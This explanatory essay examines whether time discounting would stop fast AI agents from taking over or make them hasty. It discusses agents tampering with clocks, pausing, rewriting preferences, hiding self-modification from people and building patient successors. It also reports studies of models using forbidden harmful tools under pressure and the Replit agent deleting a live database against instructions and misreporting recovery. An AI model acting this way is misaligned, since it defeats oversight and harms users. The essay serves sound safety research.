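A paused agent can't defend what it owns from rivals. It could leave a simple program running to watch for them and wake it, but a rival with a speed factor of a million would do more than 11 subjective days of work in each second before the agent woke. The agent might also be shut down during the pause, and that risk depends on calendar time rather than on how much the agent thinks. At a constant shutdown rate of 20% a year, pausing reduces the expected value of a result by 0.05% for a one-day pause and almost 10% for a six-month pause. Neither loss would change the agent's decision in the examples above.

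Other work gives an agent little reason not to pause if that work can wait. Suppose an agent with a speed factor of a million earns 1 unit of value per subjective year by solving mathematical problems. At a discount rate of 3% per subjective year, all its future work is worth 33 units. If the problems will still be there tomorrow, the agent loses nothing by pausing for a day, because no subjective time passes during the pause. It would therefore pause for a test result worth only 0.01 units. But if it has to give up its computers tomorrow, it would lose practically all of the 33 units by pausing, so it would pause only for a result worth more than that.

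Coordination matters if the agent runs as many copies, because a copy that kept running while the others paused could use up the resources they were saving. Developers may also prevent an agent from pausing, or keep giving it new tasks.

### Changing the clock

An agent could escape its discount by pausing itself. Developers can prevent this by making the discount depend on wall-clock time, which keeps passing while the agent is off. But running the agent faster then no longer makes it more impatient, so developers who want a short horizon have to deliberately choose a steep discount rate. If value halved with every 20 hours of delay, for example, the agent would reject any takeover that needed more than 84 days. A speed factor of a million would give it 230,000 subjective years to plan in those 84 days, so speeding it up would help it find a takeover that was quick enough.

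An agent that discounts by wall-clock time also needs a signal for the time, and it may be able to change that signal. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* warns that an AI would by default take control of its clock and set it to minus infinity. Suppose each paperclip counts for 0.65^H, where H is the clock's reading in hours when the AI makes it. Setting the clock back a week multiplies the value of every new paperclip by about 3 × 10^31. One new paperclip then counts for more than the Earth's mass in paperclips would have before the change. Impatience wouldn't deter the AI, because the benefit is immediate.

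Whether the agent has a reason to tamper with its clock depends on what it values. If it cares about when paperclips really come into existence, it has a reason to keep the clock accurate, because a false clock would only mislead it. It has a reason to tamper if it cares instead about a score that a computer calculates from the clock's reading. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes the general problem that short-sighted agents have an incentive to tamper with whatever physically produces their reward, even the brain chemistry of a person whose approval they want.

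An agent that could stop its clock would no longer lose anything by waiting, so it would wait for laboratory tests to finish, but also for a slow takeover to succeed.

*Can time preferences make AI safe?* considers two ways to tell an AI the time. One is to track some process inside the model and estimate statistically how it relates to real time. This would work badly for a fast agent. If developers moved the model to hardware ten times as fast without recalibrating, it would count ten days for every real day. The count would also stop whenever the model paused.

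The other is a hardware clock driven by radioactive decay. A detector that registers an average of 1,000 decays per second could measure a day to within about ten seconds, after correcting for the source's gradual weakening. The agent could do almost nothing to change the decay rate. But it might put a sheet of lead in front of the detector or replace the signal on its way to the computer, so developers would have to keep the whole device out of its reach.

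In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) mention another method, though for now it is less practical than using lead. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Under Einstein's theory of relativity, less time passes for a fast traveler, so an AGI might change how much time had elapsed for it by traveling at close to the speed of light. At 99.5% of that speed, a decay clock on board would run at a tenth of its rate on Earth without any tampering.

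Developers could also do without a clock. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent maximizes its reward within each episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. Power in the outside world would therefore come too late to help it, and neither pausing nor a false clock would change that. But at a speed factor of a million, a one-hour session gives the agent 114 subjective years to think about the operator, and if a longer episode meant more reward, it might try to persuade the operator to stay.

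### Changing its own preferences

In an online discussion of impatient AI, one participant expected any competent agent to notice that its time discount interfered with its goals and to remove the discount. Another replied that the discount is part of the goal. An agent that wants results now has no reason to make itself patient, because it would then get fewer results now.

That reply is right about exponential discounting, which removes the same fraction of a reward's value for each day of delay, but not about hyperbolic discounting, in which the first days of delay reduce the value most. In an example from Miller and Yampolskiy, an agent gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + t). On Tuesday it will be able to choose between 16 units that day and 30 on Wednesday. The table compares this agent with an exponential discounter that halves a reward's value for each day of delay.

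| Discounting | Day | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | Monday | 8 | 10 | 30 on Wednesday |
| Hyperbolic | Tuesday | 16 | 15 | 16 on Tuesday |
| Exponential | Monday | 8 | 7.5 | 16 on Tuesday |
| Exponential | Tuesday | 16 | 15 | 16 on Tuesday |

On Monday, the hyperbolic agent can foresee that on Tuesday it will make a choice it now considers wrong, so it has a reason to alter itself before then. The exponential agent has no such reason, because on Tuesday it will still prefer the same choice.

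Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly when an agent will keep to its plans. Let w(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives at step k to a reward at a later step t. Its plans stay consistent in every possible environment if and only if

w(k, t) = a(k) × w(1, t)

where a(k) is the same for all later rewards. In other words, the passage of time may scale all the remaining weights up or down together, but may not change their ratios. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, exponential discounting is the only kind that meets this condition. A fixed cut-off date meets it too, since rewards before the date keep their full weight and later ones stay at zero.

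An agent whose horizon always lies the same number of steps ahead can keep postponing what it planned to do. Lattimore and Hutter imagine an agent that counts only rewards at the present step and the next. It can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At each step the agent plans to collect the larger reward at the next one, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 per step would wait two steps and take the 3/4.

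Exponential discounting by subjective time also meets the condition if the agent's speed changes on a schedule it knows. The relative weight of two future rewards depends only on how much thinking the agent will do between them, which stays the same as the rewards get closer. A planned hardware upgrade therefore gives the agent no reason to rewrite its discount rate. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an almost consistent agent loses little by changing its mind.

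A hyperbolic discounter that rewrote itself would become steadily more patient. According to Miller and Yampolskiy, it could replace the weight 1/(1 + t) with

1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the time since the change. Its later selves would then weigh rewards exactly as it does at the moment of the change. Take an agent with a speed factor of 1,000 that counts t in subjective days. At first, a one-day laboratory test removes 99.9% of a result's value. A hundred wall-clock days after the change, the test removes only 1%.

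Hyperbolic discounting would be a poor safeguard even if the agent never changed itself. The agent would skip a one-day test of a compound if it gained by releasing the compound at once and any harm came a day later. But it would still be patient enough to pursue a takeover. A takeover that yields 10^30 paperclips in six months would be worth about 5 × 10^24 paperclips to it today, because the weight falls in inverse proportion to the delay instead of halving again and again.

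Miller and Yampolskiy think an AGI could well have preferences that are inconsistent over time. Economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options without contradiction and chooses the best. Such an agent doesn't have to discount exponentially, and Paul Samuelson, who introduced the exponential formula in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary. Most other formulas produce inconsistent preferences, so preferences that emerged unpredictably from an AGI's code would almost certainly be inconsistent, and preferences copied from people might be. The argument is weaker if training produces a discount per step, since the standard formula in reinforcement learning is exponential.

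An inconsistent AGI wouldn't necessarily fix itself. Its developers might have blocked changes to its preferences, or it might dislike such changes for their own sake. It might also delay the change until people no longer controlled it, to hide that it could alter itself. Or it could constrain its later self instead, for example by giving it less information or intelligence, so that following the old plan seemed safer than making a new one.

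If the agent could do none of this, its inconsistency might itself make it hasty. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent can take a reward worth 8 to it now or start a plan worth 9. It knows that its later self will abandon the plan for something the present self values at only 5, so it takes the 8. An agent might skip a slow test for the same reason, if it expected to lose patience before the result arrived.

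### Building patient successors

An agent with stable preferences can still build another agent with different preferences. A very impatient agent doesn't care what its successors value after their first few minutes.

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) makes a parallel argument about agents with modest goals. A satisficer is content once its expected result reaches some target, such as nine paperclips. An easy way to reach the target may be to become or build a maximizer, which wants as many paperclips as possible. One reader added that the maximizer might then carry on unsupervised after its builder was satisfied. Others objected that a satisficer whose utility stops rising at nine gains nothing from a maximizer that makes more. But such a satisficer is indifferent to the extra paperclips, so it will build the maximizer if doing so is slightly easier.

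The same holds for impatience. Suppose an agent with a speed factor of a million and a discount rate of 3% per subjective year needs a helper for a ten-minute job. It can build an impatient helper, or a patient one that would finish a minute sooner. One minute is 1.9 subjective years, so the patient helper raises the value of the job by about 6%. If that helper disempowers humanity a year later, any loss to the builder is a million subjective years away, so the builder gives it essentially no weight when choosing.

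An impatient agent that builds a helper would care about the helper's patience if it handed over everything it had. A patient successor in control of a paperclip factory might spend the first hour building more machines, even though its builder wanted paperclips in the next ten minutes. So an impatient agent has a reason not to replace itself with a patient one, but little reason to avoid making patient tools or leaving them running.

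*Open Problems with Myopia* lists properties that a reliably short-sighted agent would need. One is that the agent never creates, or turns itself into, an agent that lacks them. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, fails this requirement because an agent that follows it would do better on many problems by rewriting itself to follow a different theory. One reader thought the requirement would be hard to guarantee in any case, because long-term values seem likely to win out when an agent reasons for long enough.

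Patience could also spread without anybody deciding to build a patient agent. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Alex Mallen (2026) examines AIs that want to score well in training and evaluation. Many such goals are "myopic in calendar-time", but Mallen doubts that they would stay that way during use. One copy might form a long-term goal by chance, or from a very ambitious task, and pass that goal on through memory files or shared messages. That copy would have a reason to recruit others and protect its influence, and copies that want only their current reward would have much less reason to resist.

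Mallen calls the analysis speculative, but speed would make the problem worse. If 10,000 copies each run at 1,000 times human speed, together they go through 10 million subjective years in one calendar year. If the chance that a copy forms a lasting long-term goal is one in a million per subjective year, this would happen about ten times per calendar year.

All four changes weaken the hope that impatience would prevent takeovers, but they differ in what they do to the fear of haste.

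| Change | Effect on the hope that impatience prevents takeovers | Effect on the fear of haste |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Weakens it, since a slow takeover costs no subjective time | Weakens it, since a slow test costs none either |
| Stopping the clock | Weakens it | Weakens it, unless the tampering itself does harm |
| Rewriting a hyperbolic discount | Weakens it, though this discount gave little protection | Weakens it for later decisions, but not for today's |
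| Building a patient successor | Weakens it | Leaves it in place, since the builder still hurries |

Pausing is the easiest of these for developers to exploit, because they may be able to control when an agent pauses. If they let an agent pause only during approved tests, one that discounts by subjective time would lose nothing by waiting for the results, but it would still discount the payoff of a six-month takeover for every subjective year the takeover took.

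## What present AI systems show about time and haste

Nobody has tested an agent that runs a thousand times faster than a person and discounts future rewards by subjective time. Three kinds of experiment address the question more directly than theory can. Researchers have asked models to choose between money now and money later, tested whether agents can tell how long their work takes, and observed what agents do when they have to wait or hurry.

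### Choices between money now and money later

Early language models answered such questions impatiently. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) offered models up to $1,000 after delays of one month to 50 years, and described their choices with the formula

x / (1 + k × d)

where x is the sum of money, d the delay and k the discount rate. Every model discounted more steeply than people do.

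A more recent experiment had the opposite result. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's small Qwen3 models a standard 27-question test. People typically have a k of about 0.013 per day on this test, which means that a reward loses half its value after 77 days. The models' k was below 0.005, so a reward took more than 200 days to lose half its value. The studies used different models and questions, so they don't show that models in general have become more patient.

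Both studies used a hyperbolic discount curve. This curve also fits GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fits them poorly. The hyperbolic curve tends to fit larger models better than smaller ones. With a discount rate (k) of 0.005 per day, it halves a payment's value at a delay of 200 days and leaves about 5% at ten years. An exponential curve with the same 200-day half-life would leave about three millionths at ten years. If a model applied the hyperbolic curve to a takeover, a ten-year delay would hardly discourage it.

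A model can show a low discount rate on a questionnaire without understanding delays. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and specified when the investor needed the money. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its answer depended on the order of the options, and raising the larger sum from $100,000 to $500,000 barely changed it.

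Anthropic's Claude models chose correctly at least 95% of the time, but the smaller ones relied on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. Of 29 other models, only some of the most capable, including GPT-5.4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 95%.

### How easily the answers change

A one-line instruction would have little effect on a model's discount rate if that rate were stable. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. They then gave the models a list of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and the models picked the first one where they would take the later payment.

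The researchers used the answers to calculate the fraction of its value that a payment kept when it was delayed. This fraction could range from 0.62 to 0.95, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini covered nearly the whole range. Some models, including GPT-4o, valued delayed payments less when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time, while the answers of GPT-4o and a small Llama model were so scattered that the researchers compared them to random numbers.

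The two responsive models preferred earlier payments when told that they were living through a disaster, and later payments when told that they were a finance minister. They were also patient when told to answer as an AI.

This test can detect only very steep discounting. A payment that keeps 95% of its value over four weeks loses value at about 67% a year. A model that discounted at 3% a year would therefore give the same answers as one that discounted at 60%.

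Other prompts have similar effects. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that the wording of a choice between sooner and later rewards affects models much as it affects people. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that a Qwen3 model told to feel fear almost never gambled, while one told to feel anger sometimes gambled at unfavorable odds. These choices involved risk but no delay. Releasing an untested compound is also a gamble, so a prompt could make an agent skip a test by changing its attitude to risk, even if its patience stayed the same.

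Researchers can also change a model's apparent patience by altering its internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues copied the internal activity from one prompt into the model's processing of another and checked whether the model's choice changed. Using this and other methods, they traced the preference in the 4-billion-parameter model mainly to layers 17 to 35. A simple classifier using the activity at layer 26 could tell short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy.

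They then added a fixed pattern of activity to the model as it ran. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and reversing the pattern made the model favor the short term. A stronger push made its writing worse. The method worked poorly at layer 26, even though that was the best place to read the preference. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* reports large shifts in both directions in a 32-billion-parameter model. Developers might one day set an agent's patience this way, but so far the method has mostly changed answers to questions.

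### Whether models know how long things take

A language model reads text and has no internal clock. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) compared four models' estimates of how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing code or summarizing a text, with the time they took. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times too high and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too high. Two small open models typically guessed 0.55 and 0.78 of the true time, and their guesses had no significant relationship to how long the tasks took.

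The models were also poor at judging which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 pairs, the task that seemed harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 got only two right. After working as an agent on jobs that ran for ten minutes, GPT-4o estimated that they had taken 30 seconds. Since the same model can guess far too high before a task and far too low after one, no single correction would fix its estimates.

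Language models generally associate longer answers with longer writing times. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six open models could identify which of two answers had taken longer to generate, using 300 pairs. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time without hints, and at least 93% of the time when given each answer's token count. With added timestamps showing that the shorter answer had taken longer, the smallest Qwen model still mostly picked the longer answer and was right only 13% of the time, while QwQ-32B, which reasons before it answers, was right 99% of the time.

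Agents that can check a clock do much better. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents 222 tasks and asked them to work on each for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did each task three times, with the longest requested time typically 16 times the shortest.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
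|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9-fold | 1.9-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8-fold | 5.0-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2-fold | 12.1-fold |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to spend. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one question, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, and answered after 15 minutes. Astra kept closer to the requested time and showed no sign of hurry in 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, where it seemed to finish early and then slept until its time was up.

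The researchers also asked the agents how long their finished runs had taken. With a tool that reported elapsed time, the agents were almost exactly right. With only the timestamps in its own records, Sol was typically off by 7%. When the researchers removed every clue about time, Sol was typically off by a factor of 5.4, and Astra and Fable by a factor of about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short question-answering tasks.

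Agents may also look for a clock to find out how much time is left. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents, probably from OpenAI's internal runs, that had used an outside signal to work out when their runs would end. Developers who rely on a secret cut-off date therefore risk an agent discovering it.

### Discounting without a clock

Errors like these would distort any discount the agent calculated for itself. Suppose a reward halves in value for every hour of delay, and a task takes one hour, so the reward should keep 50% of its value. An agent that expects the task to take 6.1 hours would value the reward at only 1.5% of the full amount, and would seem far more impatient than its designers intended. The figure would be 68% if the agent expected the task to take 33 minutes.

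Discounting by subjective time has the same problem. To discount the result of a one-day laboratory test, an agent that keeps running while it waits must know how much thinking it will do in a day. That depends on its speed, which depends on hardware it can't see. Without a clock or a measurement of its own speed, an agent can't accurately discount future results by either wall-clock or subjective time.

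Training could still make an agent hurry. If developers penalize long or slow answers, their software measures the length or time, and the agent only has to learn which habits earn more reward. But those habits might not change when the agent moves to faster hardware.

Speed can affect a current language model's choices only by changing the text it reads. If two computers run the same model on the same text, the model assigns the same probabilities to what comes next, even if one computer is a thousand times faster. But if a fast agent keeps checking on a laboratory test, then before the result arrives it will have added thousands of checks to the text the model reads.

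### Waiting for something to happen

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks on imitation websites where an agent has to wait, such as watching a share price until it reaches $500. In the standard version, the agent might have to wait up to ten minutes. The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 in a version where events unfolded four times as slowly, which for the agent is roughly like running four times as fast in an unchanged world.

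One study compared two ways for an AI agent to wait. The first tool let the agent sleep for a number of seconds it chose. The second watched the page and woke the agent when the event it was waiting for seemed to have happened.

| Tool | Longest wait | Tasks completed | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 10 minutes | 68% | $1.17 |
| Sleep | 40 minutes | 56% | $4.65 |
| Watch the page | 10 minutes | 75% | $0.23 |
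| Watch the page | 40 minutes | 69% | $0.48 |

When GPT-5.4 had the sleep tool, most of its failures on the slower tasks came from stopping too early. Agents with this tool often slept for only five to ten seconds at a time, or didn't sleep at all.

The agent may have misunderstood the task, even though its behavior looks like impatience. It ended some runs by reporting that it had checked and found nothing, as if the user had asked it to look once. Long records of repeated checks might also have confused it.

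The better results with the second tool don't rule out impatience either. An agent that discounts by subjective time would also wait more willingly when a tool monitors for it, because it does less thinking during the wait. To separate the explanations, researchers could let the agent sleep through the whole wait but fill its records with the checks it would have made. If it still gave up early, the records would be the cause.

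Waiting can also be needlessly expensive. *The Agent Board* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating agents, compares the costs. Suppose each check costs c, and every check adds h to the cost of each one, because the agent has to reread a longer record. Then n checks cost

n × c + h × n × (n + 1) / 2

An agent that checks on a one-day test every ten minutes makes 144 checks, at a total cost of 144c + 10,440h. If the agent stops and the software restarts it when the result arrives, the cost is about 2c, however long the test takes. Developers can therefore remove one reason for an agent to give up on slow feedback without changing what the agent values.

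### Hurrying when told to hurry

Mild time pressure seems to do little harm when a task has no dangerous shortcut. Wang and colleagues gave six models 2,017 questions, with and without a message that the user was in a hurry. With the message, answers were on average 11% shorter for common-sense questions, 8% shorter for school mathematics and 5.5% shorter for advanced science. Accuracy hardly changed on the first two, and five of the six models did slightly better on the science questions.

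The same researchers built a game in which a model has to find a hidden bomb on a grid of 64 squares before it explodes. Reasoning uses up time, for example five seconds for every 500 tokens. Two of the four models tested reasoned less at each step as time ran out.

In a harder version, the bomb moves, and the model can either use a move to locate it or advance on old information. This resembles, on a small scale, the choice between testing a compound and releasing it at once. But the paper's main results concern how much the models reasoned, so they don't show whether the models skipped more checks as time ran out.

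### Pressure and forbidden shortcuts

The most direct evidence on dangerous shortcuts comes from *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), which gave 12 models simulated jobs in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources. In each job, a model could use a safe tool or a harmful one that the rules explicitly prohibited. The safe tool always returned an error, and the model was told that the error wasn't its fault. The researchers then sent up to 12 increasingly insistent messages. There were six sets of messages, one about time and the others about matters such as money, scarce resources and the model's own survival.

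The table shows how often some of the models used the harmful tool.

| Model | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% |

These results support the fear that an agent in a hurry will break rules, but they are weaker evidence about time than they first seem, because the averages combine all six kinds of pressure. Even in the messages about time, as the deadline fell from more than six months to less than an hour, the losses from delay grew and the senders became more senior. A model might have been responding to the sender's rank rather than the deadline.

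The pressured models also had more opportunities to misbehave, with up to 156 turns to use the harmful tool, compared with at most 12 for the unpressured models. Some of the increase in misbehavior could come from the extra turns and repeated errors. A fairer comparison would also give the unpressured models up to 156 turns, with neutral messages in place of the threats.

The safe tool never worked, so patience could not help. An agent waiting for a laboratory result that is certain to arrive tomorrow is in a very different situation. A model may have used the harmful tool because it correctly predicted that nothing else would finish the task. Some models abandoned the task instead, as GPT-4o did at about half of the pressure levels.

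When asked, the models correctly answered in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool. Yet giving that tool a harmless-sounding name raised its average use under pressure from 46.9% to 64.2%, even though the deadlines and the warning about its consequences stayed the same. Hurry therefore can't explain the increase. The models seem to have relied partly on the tool's name to judge how dangerous it was.

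*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues more broadly that deadlines, tight budgets and unreliable tools create a conflict between finishing a task and obeying safety rules, and that an agent trained to be helpful may put the task first. If so, an agent could take dangerous shortcuts under a deadline even if it valued next year's outcomes as much as today's.

Agents also break rules when nobody pushes them. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), eight models in simulated economies broke safety rules in 10% to 30% of cases where nobody asked for a violation. Pressure from another simulated character raised a small Qwen model's rate from 29.5% to 48.1%, but GPT-5.4's rate fell slightly, from 11.4% to 9.4%. An experiment on haste therefore needs to measure how often agents break the rules when they have plenty of time.

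### A deleted database

In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building. Lemkin had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked when its queries returned no data. It also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

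The agent acted quickly and without asking, so the case resembles the accidents people fear from impatient agents. But its statement that it panicked is weak evidence, since a language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match the cause of its behavior. At least four causes could produce the same deletion, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Possible cause | Change that should prevent the deletion |
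|---|---|
| Haste | Permission or refusal that arrives immediately |
| Confusion | Correct information about why the queries returned no data |
| Poor instructions | A clear ban on changes |
| Missing safeguards | No power to delete live data |

Lemkin says he had already given clear instructions. Confusion probably contributed, since the agent was also wrong about whether the data could be recovered. A safeguard was certainly missing, because the agent was able to delete live data without approval. Haste may also have contributed, but a single incident can't establish that. To find out, researchers would have to recreate the situation many times and vary how long the agent had to wait for Lemkin's reply.

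### What an experiment on speed would need

Answers about money are poor evidence of how an agent would behave in such a situation. A model that chooses $20 next month receives no money and doesn't have to wait. It may be repeating what people say about saving, or giving the answer the user seems to want. Its answer also doesn't show whether it measures the delay in calendar days or in its own thinking.

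None of these studies varies an agent's speed while holding its task and discount rate fixed. SentinelBench comes closest, but it slows the environment instead of speeding up the agent, and it doesn't measure discounting or include a harmful shortcut. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest testing whether much faster models estimate time better, but their experiments did not control speed.

Existing models would be enough for a first experiment. Researchers could give GPT-6 Astra a simulated compound to release, a safety test that takes ten minutes of real time, and no deadline. They would run it in standard mode and in fast mode, which is up to eight times as fast, and count how often it released the compound untested. The software would pause the agent until the result arrived in half the runs, and let it keep running and check for the result in the other half.

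If the agent discounted by wall-clock time, it should skip the test equally often at both speeds. If it discounted by subjective time, it should skip the test more often in fast mode, but only when it had to keep running during the wait and had information about its speed. The researchers would therefore need to give it that information in only some runs. They would also need runs in which the result was available immediately, to count the releases unrelated to waiting.

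An eightfold difference might be too small to reveal a mild discount. At 3% per subjective year, a ten-minute test would barely matter even to an agent a thousand times as fast as a person, because it would last only a week of the agent's subjective time. The bomb game could cover a much wider range, because the researchers choose how many seconds pass in the game for each token. They could change only that number to make the same model a thousand times faster within the game, then count how often it gave up a move to find out where the bomb was.
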